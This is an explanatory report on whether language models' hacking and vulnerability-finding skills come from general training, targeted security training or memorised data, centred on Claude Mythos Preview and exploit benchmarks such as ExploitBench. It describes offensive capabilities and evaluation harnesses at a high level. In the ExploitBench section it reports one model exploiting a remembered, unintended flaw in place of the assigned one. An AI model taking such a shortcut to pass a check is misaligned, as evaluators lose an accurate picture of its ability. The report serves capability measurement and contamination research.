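# Transfer of General Language-Model Training to Cybersecurity Tasks

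## What "without security training" can mean

Large language models learn patterns from large collections of text and code, and can then answer questions, write programs and operate other software. Some can also find security flaws in programs, write code that varies in how well it resists attack, and carry out practice attacks on test networks. Developers sell most of these models as general products, so it is not obvious where the security skill comes from. It could come from general training in language, reasoning and programming, from extra training aimed at security, or from memory of published security material.

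Transfer means success on security tasks that comes from abilities learned on other material. The extent of transfer matters for prediction. If security skill comes with general skill, every company that improves a model's programming also improves its ability to attack and defend systems, intentionally or not. If the skill depends on security data, a company can withhold it by leaving that data out. And if a model mostly remembers, its score on old flaws is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that general improvements also bring "capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". This claim of transfer is hard to assess, partly because "without security training" has at least four meanings, and a model can fit one without fitting the others.

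### How developers make a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a piece of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. A large model goes through trillions of tokens. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data.

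Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller collection that the developer has chosen, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not need example answers. The model attempts a task, an automatic check decides whether it succeeded, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. This method suits programming, where a computer can run tests on the result, and it also suits security. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a collection of 658 competition challenges for training, many of which come with a small program that checks a submitted answer.

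According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in AI have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power when models are used. Describing only the pretraining data therefore leaves out much of what shapes a current model.

### Flaws, attacks and three kinds of task

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security rules, for instance by reading another user's files. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something those rules forbid. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of individual known vulnerabilities, and CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is the public list of types of weakness, so thousands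 of CVE entries can fall under one CWE entry. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores, affected products and links to the CVE records. Anyone can download this material, and people use it to train security models. The data for *MiST* (2026), a project in deliberate security training, included 156,834 CVE records.

Researchers test models on three kinds of task. One is identifying vulnerabilities, where the model reads code and reports whether it contains a flaw, and preferably where. The easy way to score this is to compare the model's yes-or-no answers with the labels in a dataset, often using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of flaws the model caught. Producing an input that makes the program misbehave is more convincing, because a machine can confirm the misbehavior.

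In secure coding tasks, a program must do its job and also pass a security check. A program that refuses all input is secure but doesn't do its job. This category also includes repairing flawed programs, which must meet the same two conditions once repaired.

In the last family of tasks, the model simulates an attacker. A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that a contestant solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is an isolated network for practising or measuring attacks, where the attacker must reach a set goal through a series of steps. In both, the model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and memory and limits its turns or time.

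Scores depend heavily on how attempts are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports running each capture-the-flag task 16 times and giving credit if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which measures the best the model can do. For CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, it reports single-attempt scores, which measure consistency. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's cyber range has no active defenders and less clutter than a real network.

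### Four readings of the phrase

The strictest reading is that the model saw no security text in pretraining, which is false of ordinary large models. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2013 to 2024 that developers use for pretraining. It identified about 125 million documents on cybersecurity, containing 89.8 billion tokens. That is only 0.52% of the tokens in the collection (another passage of the paper gives 0.77%), but it is more than a fifth the size of the filtered web crawl used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That crawl had about 410 billion tokens, according to the extended version of *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research practice in this field.

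The count is rough because the classifier makes mistakes. About 94% of the pages it flagged in its validation set were about security, but security pages were much more common there than they are on the open web, so the share flagged by mistake is probably higher in practice. Even if half the flagged documents were mistakes, tens of billions of tokens would remain. Suryanto and colleagues also collected specific public sources, including 194,134 entries from the National Vulnerability Database, the CWE list, and 596 competition write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge. A general web crawler can reach the same kinds of pages.

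Code datasets also contain security material. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, a large public dataset for training models on code. It compared the dataset's files with the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects to find later versions that fixed a bug or a known vulnerability. Even the cleaned, deduplicated edition contained files affected by 6,947 known CVEs. These files are not labeled as vulnerable, so a model trained on them gets no sign that the code is flawed. But the same public repositories also contain the patches and the messages in which programmers explain them. Only a model trained from scratch on data filtered to remove security material could meet the strictest reading of "without security training", and a controlled test of transfer would use such a model.

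A weaker reading is that the developer did no fine-tuning on security data. A separate reading is that reinforcement learning included no security tasks. For most leading models, only the developer knows whether either is true. Both are false of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI said it trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview for its hacking skills.

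The boundary is also unclear. A developer that rewards a model for fixing bugs in open-source projects will probably include some security bugs without planning to, and could still honestly deny any "explicit" security training. Outsiders would need to see the task list to know what such a denial rules out.

In the weakest sense, "without security training" means that the prompt contained no worked examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) compares it with few-shot use, where the prompt includes some examples, and with fine-tuning, for which the researchers collected about 510,000 flawed pieces of code in seven programming languages. Anyone who can see the prompt can check whether a test was zero-shot, but this doesn't show what the model was trained on. "Zero-shot" is also easy to confuse with "zero-day". OpenAI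 ran CVE-Bench in the benchmark's "zero-day" configuration, in which the prompt does not describe the flaw. The flaws are public, though, and a model's training data may well have included descriptions of them.

### Four ways to reach a right answer

Suppose that a small program prints name badges. One function copies the visitor's name into a row of 16 storage slots and never checks how long the name is. The next slot holds the colour of the badge, so a name of 17 letters changes the colour. A model reads the function and reports the missing length check. It could have got there in any of these ways:

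- Item recall: the badge program is public, somebody reported this very flaw, and the report was in the training data. The model repeats it.
- Pattern recall: the model never saw the badge program, but it saw thousands of published flaws in which a copy into a fixed space lacked a length check, and this function looks like them.
- General security knowledge: the model has read that a program should never trust the length of what a user types, and it applies the rule here.
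- Transfer: the model knows from ordinary programming how storage works. It follows the function through with a 17-letter name, finds that the last letter lands on the badge colour, and reports that something has gone wrong. This needs no security text at all.

The four reports could be identical word for word. Testing the model on a program written after its knowledge cutoff rules out item recall but not pattern recall, since a missing length check in new code looks much like one from twenty years ago. A single analysis can also combine categories. A human expert, for example, recognizes a familiar pattern first and then reasons it through, and people accept this as legitimate. Pattern recall may be enough for a defender cleaning up old code, but it is a worse basis for predicting how the model will handle unfamiliar kinds of flaws.

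Huang, Valentim and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning* how much less reliable surface patterns can become over time. They trained several small classifiers to sort malicious web traffic into 15 types of attack. With training and test data mixed at random, every conventional method scored above 84%. When the test data came from a later period than the training data, accuracy fell by almost 30%, and a method that only counts words (66%) beat a fine-tuned code model (62%). These systems are far smaller than current language models, so the size of the drop does not carry over, but the same mechanism might affect the larger models.

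General security knowledge should be measured separately, because knowing about attacks is different from carrying one out. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) introduces CTFKnow, a benchmark that draws on public write-ups to test technical knowledge apart from the ability to solve a whole challenge.

### Memory in competition results

Item recall is the easiest of the four to catch. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the written description of a challenge, without the program they would need to analyse, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a relatively easy public contest. The percentages fit only two flags out of 27, but a model is very unlikely to guess such a string by luck. No model produced a complete flag on NYU-CTF, a harder set.

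Benkraouda and colleagues then renamed or reworded challenges that each model had already solved. Solve rates fell by at most 5 points on picoCTF and by about 8 to 30 points on NYU-CTF. The researchers take the drop as a sign that models rely on surface cues, though most of the solving is real analysis. The claim about real analysis is well supported. The drop is harder to interpret because each model had one attempt per challenge, and a model that solved a hard task once will sometimes fail it the next time, even if the task hasn't changed. That would also explain why the drop was larger on NYU-CTF, which showed almost no sign of memorised flags.

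Another approach is to read the log of what the model did. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges, using two language models as judges and human reviewers for the doubtful cases. Depending on the benchmark, they found a real exploit in the logs for 62–87% of the recovered flags. Few of the others were simply remembered. In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these and remembered nine. However, this method can't reliably distinguish a model that remembers a write-up and carries out its steps from one that works out the steps itself, because both leave much the same log.

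Comparisons between old and new challenges point in different directions. In *CTFusion* (2026), most combinations of model and harness solved NYU-CTF tasks, which date from 2017 to 2023, more than twice as often as tasks in live contests. In *AICrypto* (2025), a set of cryptography tests, models tended to do worse on the 85 of 150 challenges that had official solutions online than on the rest. Both comparisons use different tasks, so a difference in difficulty could explain either result. *CTFusion* cites contest ratings that suggest comparable difficulty, but concedes that the two effects are very hard to separate.

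Training on competition material makes this worse. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes developers turning contest write-ups into training data while other researchers use the same pool of contests to test models. It calls for standard rules to keep training and test material separate.

### How common leakage is in the research

Contamination means that training data contains test items or text that gives away their answers. Data leakage is a slightly wider term that also covers other information a model would not have in real use. The broadest survey of data leakage is *Chasing Shadows*, a paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). A team of 15 reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers per paper. They marked data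 leakage as present in 15 papers, partly present in 5 and likely present in 27, for a total of 47, or 65% (a later passage in the paper gives 57%). Only ten of the 47 discussed the problem.

Most of that 65% is suspected rather than proven. Reviewers could choose "likely" when the test data had been online before the model's cutoff, or when the developer had disclosed too little to tell. Their initial agreement on leakage was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More than half of the 72 papers concerned the safety of language models themselves, not their use on security tasks. The survey does establish that readers of this literature usually cannot rule leakage out.

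Evertz and colleagues also measured the effect of leakage by fine-tuning a small code model to detect vulnerabilities with part of the test set included in its training data. With 20% of the test items leaked, the F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more. They describe their case studies as illustrative lower bounds. "Lower bound" seems too strong for this case study, because the model trained on the leaked items ten times with the answers included, which is much heavier exposure than a web page that appears once in pretraining.

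Evertz and colleagues searched for leakage in existing models and found none. They took PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities in well-known open-source projects, and gave seven models the first half of a programmer's note on a code change, or of a function, to complete. None of the models reproduced any of the 100 notes or 100 functions, even approximately. The relevant repositories also did not appear in the web crawls that OpenAI had listed for GPT-3. Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. It is good evidence that the models had not memorized the data word for word, but weaker evidence that they were not trained on it. Developers also train on code collections taken directly from repositories, such as The Stack v2, and a model that cannot reproduce a function may still have learned that it was vulnerable.

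## Claude Mythos Preview and the claim that its skills emerged

The best-known claim of transfer concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic worried that attackers would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit flaws, so it did not release the model to the public and gave access only to about 40 organizations that would use it to secure software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic also said that it had not set out to teach the model these skills, though Beren Millidge, an outside researcher, suspects that it had.

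### What Anthropic wrote

The claim comes from Anthropic's red team, which tests what the company's models could do in an attacker's hands. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and that they "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It adds that the same improvements help the model both patch and exploit flaws.

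"These capabilities" refers to a series of earlier results, two of which are quantified. In one test, models tried to build exploits from flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a benchmark version of the test, which has 250 attempts according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Both models worked on a stripped-down copy of the browser that lacked some of its main defenses.

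For the other test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. It graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

The system card, which Anthropic published the same day, reports cybersecurity scores and safeguards but does not explain where the skills came from. It describes the training only in general terms, listing public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model a well-behaved assistant. It does not list the reinforcement-learning tasks, on security or anything else.

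Anthropic comes closest to explaining the gains in a passage about whether AI had sped up the company's research. It combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general ability. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to advances by human researchers, but it keeps those advances secret. It does not single out security in the passage, which is about general ability.

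### What the wording leaves open

On a natural reading, Anthropic's statement rules out a program whose purpose was to make Mythos Preview good at finding and exploiting flaws. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for working exploits, run in order to build that skill, would make the statement false. But the words "explicitly" and "to have" leave room for a good deal of other training:

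- Pretraining on security text, which is almost certain.
- Reinforcement learning on general programming tasks, some of which involve security bugs.
- Security puzzles that Anthropic used to teach persistence or tool use, with security skill as a side effect.
- Synthetic data from an older model that had itself received security training.
- Training in defense, meaning finding and patching flaws.

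Anthropic may have trained Mythos Preview on defensive tasks, since it had done so with an earlier model. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team at Anthropic worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws in code, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favors attackers, such as advanced exploitation. In the same post, Anthropic described Claude's earlier security skills as byproducts of building generally useful assistants, and said it did not want to rely on such byproducts alone. Neither the red-team post nor the system card, published six months later, mentions whether this work had continued. If it had, the phrase "did not explicitly train" could be true of building exploits but misleading about finding flaws.

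Some coverage omitted these distinctions. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* states that Anthropic did not train the model "on security-related tasks" at all, which is a much stronger claim than Anthropic made.

Even if the statement is complete, it describes what the developer set out to do, not what the model draws on when it succeeds, so it is not a claim of pure transfer. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", which is a mixture of pattern recall and general security knowledge. They also saw some item recall when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, as it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. This is one reason they turned to zero-days, which exclude item recall but not pattern recall.

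### The rival account

Beren Millidge, who works on training smaller models, wrote shortly after the announcement that most of the improvement probably came from reinforcement learning, and that cyberattack tasks had become part of Anthropic's standard training. He called this "highly speculative" and said he had no inside information. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic had never explicitly said where the abilities came from, so he seems to have missed the red team's statement.

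Anthropic's argument is short, and some of its steps are implicit:

1. Finding, patching and exploiting flaws all depend on reading code, reasoning about what it does and working for a long time without help.
2. Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at all of these.
3. Anthropic did not explicitly train it for security.
4. The security skills therefore came from the general improvement.

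The first two steps are plausible, and the system card offers some support for the second. The third relies on Anthropic's own statement, which is some evidence because, unlike Millidge, the company knows the answer. The weak point is the conclusion. It follows only if all training was either general or explicitly about security, and a large set of programming tasks with many security bugs would be neither.

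Millidge's argument has more parts:

1. When one ability improves far more than the rest, the usual cause is reinforcement learning aimed at it. A bigger pretraining run tends to produce broad, modest gains.
2. Mythos Preview improved enormously in security, substantially in programming and less in most other areas.
3. Security suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards almost perfectly. There is a huge supply of free software to practice on, and checking that an attack worked is far easier than devising one.
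4. Anthropic already had the test environments it had built for programming, and it had experience of measuring security skills for its safety evaluations.
5. Anthropic therefore probably trained the model on security tasks.

The points about suitability and equipment show that Anthropic could have done this, but much the same is true of any large AI company, so the argument depends mostly on the first two premises. The first is a rule of thumb with good precedents. Millidge cites olympiad mathematics and programming, where performance rose sharply in 2025 once companies focused on them. The second is an empirical claim about the scores.

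The two accounts also partly agree. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes produces, and a model that never completes an attack earns no reward. Millidge attributes Mythos Preview's first successes to its programming skill, so he agrees with Anthropic that they came from transfer. He disagrees about what then made the model succeed reliably.

### What each account predicts

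| | The skills followed from general gains | Anthropic trained the model on security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores across subjects | Security improves roughly in step with programming and reasoning | Security improves far more than related subjects |
| Other laboratories | They catch up when their models' general ability does, even if they do no security training | They catch up when they build similar training tasks, even with weaker general models |
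| Model size | A larger model helps if its general ability is higher | Size matters little once the training tasks exist |

### Were the gains concentrated in security?

The Firefox result fits Millidge's description, but other security scores in the system card rose less sharply. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, it succeeded on every attempt at all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, so the test had become too easy to show how much the model had improved.

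Scores in other areas also rose. On a task of speeding up a small language model's training, the average speedup rose from 34-fold with Opus 4.6 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview. On a difficult task of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, the pass rate rose from 66% to 77%. This 11-point gain and the 16-point gain on CyberGym are not strictly comparable, but they do not look very different in size.

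Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of language models, went further than Millidge. He described Mythos as "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than the previous model, in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. But the system card describes Mythos Preview as more capable than its predecessors at tasks related to biological and chemical weapons, though not by enough to change Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

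So the gain that needs a special explanation is in building exploits, and the scoring method may account for much of it. An exploit usually works only if every step works. If an exploit takes 20 steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of attempts it completes from about 1% to about 36%. A moderate, general improvement in reliability could therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new skill. This weakens Millidge's first premise, at least for tests that give little or no credit for partial success.

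The size of the gap between models in the Firefox test also depends partly on which flaws the test includes. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still led, and across both versions of the test it exploited four different flaws while Opus 4.6 exploited only one. But Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two flaws than with them. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet 4.6 had identified them as promising and spent its effort on them, but couldn't finish the exploits.

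Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the fullest outside review of the evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test building exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the largest contributions came from newer, harder exploitation tests, such as ExploitBench.

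Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 major organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the partners may have found more flaws because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

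This split between finding and exploiting flaws is weak evidence against Millidge's account. Anthropic had openly trained Sonnet 4.5 to find flaws and had said it was avoiding advanced exploitation, yet the clearest jump came in exploitation. If the company kept to its 2025 policy, that jump is evidence for general gains. Millidge's account requires the policy to have changed, and Anthropic has published nothing that mentions a change. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to show a jump.

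The showcased discoveries also do little to settle whether the skills emerged. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, so outsiders cannot tell whether its examples are typical. The article also says that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes widely used open-source software. Most of Anthropic's published examples come from such software, where pattern recall should help most.

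### How quickly did others catch up?

On the day of the announcement, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, told Axios that other companies would have similar models in 6 to 18 months. Within a month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the institute's expert-level security tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, averaged 52.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6%, but its score is a poor basis for comparison because Anthropic had tried to reduce its security skills. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network that only Mythos Preview had completed before, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

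AISI took this to mean that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. According to Digital Watch, the institute also said that if offensive skill is emerging as a byproduct of better autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. This warning depends on Anthropic's account of the cause, which AISI had not tested.

GPT-5.5 cannot serve as an independent example of emergence, because OpenAI has disclosed training its models directly on security. If both companies trained on security tasks, Millidge's account explains the similar scores just as well. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model, so OpenAI did not need the announcement to learn how well this kind of training works. That counts against one part of Millidge's essay, where he argues that this was the most dangerous information the announcement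 gave away.

The near-tie was also partly due to timing, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead of the trend and that the later Mythos Preview is seven months ahead. In late May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) still reported a large lead for Mythos Preview in building exploits, and projected that models of its level would be widely available in another 6 to 12 months.

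Longer trends offer some support for Anthropic's claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For general software tasks, results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, but it is uncertain by how much, because they could complete nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

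Security and programming skill have grown at similar rates, as we would expect if security skill comes from programming skill. But companies also use reinforcement learning heavily on programming, and if they had been adding security tasks at a similar pace, we would see the same pattern.

A better test would compare models with equal general ability from companies that put different amounts of work into security, but the available comparisons are too rough for this. In its appendix, Epoch AI lists results on CyScenarioBench, which counts only fully completed attack scenarios. Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. This difference is weak evidence of targeted training, because Gemini 3 Pro is an older model and scoring that ignores partial success exaggerates gaps here too.

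Millidge has made one prediction that could help distinguish between the accounts. He expects existing open models, which anyone can download and train further, to reach a similar level within about a year, by roughly April 2027. If an open model matched Mythos Preview at building exploits while remaining clearly weaker at general programming, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's account. If open models caught up in both skills at the same time, the result would favor neither account.

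### Did size matter?

In its 2025 post, Anthropic used "emergent abilities" to mean skills that appear as models grow larger. The April 2026 statement does not mention size, and the system card's description of the training does not say how large the model is. Millidge guesses that Mythos Preview has 10 to 20 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which would make it much larger than earlier models. He doubts that its size explains its security skills. In his team's work, small models trained on the right tasks have reached levels of performance that once required more than a trillion parameters.

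Comparisons among Anthropic's models give him some support. After the team's security work, Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1 on many security tests, although Opus 4.1 cost more and was only two months older. Sonnet 4.5 had also improved in other ways, so the security work may not fully explain these results. In the next generation, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65 on CyberGym, close to the 0.67 of the more expensive Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not said how large these models are, and price is only a rough guide to size.

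A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. The two versions presumably have the same number of parameters, in which case further training made the difference. This fits Millidge's emphasis on the later stages of training, but does not show what the training tasks were.

There is also evidence that smaller models can find flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding from its user. Scaffolding can include human expertise, and recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program. Neither result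 covers building exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead.

### What Anthropic would have to disclose

Scores measure what a finished model can do, and either account of the model's training could explain these scores. A harder benchmark would give a better estimate of the jump but wouldn't reveal its cause. The most likely explanation may lie between the two accounts. Anthropic's statement could be true as written, while security bugs in its programming tasks, and perhaps a continuation of its work on defense, still contributed a lot to the model's skills.

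The most useful disclosure would be a list of the reinforcement-learning tasks and what the automatic check rewarded in each. Outsiders would want to know how many tasks rewarded the model for crashing a program, capturing a flag or gaining forbidden access, and what share of the training those tasks made up. Millidge's hypothesis would be false if there were none. If there were many, it would hardly matter that Anthropic had included them for some other purpose. The list should also include ordinary bug-fixing tasks in which the bug was a security flaw.

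Anthropic would also need to describe the worked examples it gave the model before reinforcement learning, including any synthetic ones. Millidge thinks a model needs such examples to achieve its first successes. If Anthropic's examples included solved security problems, the model had a head start that training on general programming did not provide.

Test results from different stages of training would be even more informative. Anthropic says in the system card that it takes snapshots of a model during training. It could run the Firefox test on snapshots taken just after pretraining, after general programming practice, and before and after any security tasks. If most of the improvement came before the model had attempted a security task, that improvement would be attributable to general training.

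None of this would require Anthropic to publish its methods. When it credited the model's general gains to secret research advances, it gave external reviewers more detail than it gave the public. It could also give reviewers a count of security tasks and a set of snapshot scores to check.

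## Flaws the model cannot have read about

Outsiders without access to a developer's training records can still rule out recall of the test items by testing a model on flaws that became public after its knowledge cutoff. Comparing these scores with scores on older flaws might also show how much memory contributed to the older scores. In September 2026, OpenAI published such a comparison for two of its models. Both scored far lower on the new flaws, but memory is only one of several possible reasons.

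### ExploitBench and its 41 older flaws

The older flaws come from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a public benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. All 41 already have patches, so security researchers call them N-days rather than zero-days. V8 is a hard target, and Google still offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

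For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the patch, V8's source code, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no example exploit. The patch shows which lines were faulty, so the benchmark tests whether the model can build exploits and gives almost no evidence of whether it can find flaws. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Many of the patches in ExploitBench also include a small test that triggers the flaw.

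Lee and Brumley divide the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities on five levels:

1. Running the faulty code.
2. Making the old engine misbehave in a way that the fixed one does not.
3. Gaining some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage.
4. Reaching memory outside the sandbox.
5. Running code of the attacker's choice.

An automatic check confirms each capability, and the model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of three attempts. None of the eight publicly available models reached that level on any flaw in the same harness, though GPT-5.5 did on one flaw with OpenAI's own harness. Accounts of who ran these tests conflict. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and was not involved in the measurements,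 while Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and sent the results to the benchmark's creators to verify.

Lee and Brumley took two precautions to keep the model from relying on what it remembered. They instructed it in the prompt to ignore anything it thought it knew about a flaw, but a model may not be able to follow such an instruction. The stronger safeguard is an automatic check that runs each exploit three times and rearranges the engine's memory between runs, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. An audit found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

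The check stops a model from pasting in an old exploit unchanged, but a model could still remember how the old exploit worked and rebuild it. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorization. They concluded from the logs that the models were recalling patterns, meaning types of flaw and general methods learned in training, rather than reproducing known exploits.

### Two attempts at the same flaw

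One of the 41 flaws, CVE-2023-6702, produced both the best evidence against item recall and the clearest example of it.

The evidence against this comes from Mythos Preview. The published exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, but the model built one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators, as saying that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. He said the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". Bugcrowd, the security company where Lee's co-author David Brumley works, also says human experts had dismissed the approach, but this is probably the same judgment repeated.

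A model cannot have memorized a plan that nobody published, but the claim that this plan was unpublished depends on Lee's knowledge of what is public. He is about as well placed as anyone to judge, though nobody can search all of a model's training data. This is also a single case, which people picked out because it was remarkable. Only the plan was new; the flaw, the patch and some less reliable exploits were all public.

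According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, received the description and patch for the same flaw but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled another published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to take control of the engine. OpenAI gives this as an example of how contamination may have inflated the model's score.

The example also reveals a weakness in the benchmark. An old copy of a program contains flaws that people found later, and a model that remembers them can use them as shortcuts. Astra's attempt suggests that the benchmark needs a separate check that the model used the intended flaw, although Lee and Brumley argue that it doesn't because their automatic checks are aligned with the intended task by design. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark with 898 flaws, has such a check. Cheng and colleagues report that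 Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. The other 69 successes did not necessarily involve memory, since a model can also happen to find an easier flaw while working.

### The same test with flaws from summer 2026

OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

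| | 41 older flaws | 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 61.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, looser limits on the new flaws | 78.5% | 11.5% | 67.0 points |

The last row is there because OpenAI regards the 5.5% as an artifact of the 300-turn limit, which cut off many of Sol's attempts.

The models' knowledge cutoffs support the claim that neither was trained on text about the new flaws. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and its page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives February 16. Astra's cutoff is one month before the first of the new flaws. A longer margin would be safer, because V8's source code is public and a fix can appear there some time before anyone announces the flaw. But a fix with no explanation would help a model much less than the articles and exploits that accumulate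 around an older flaw.

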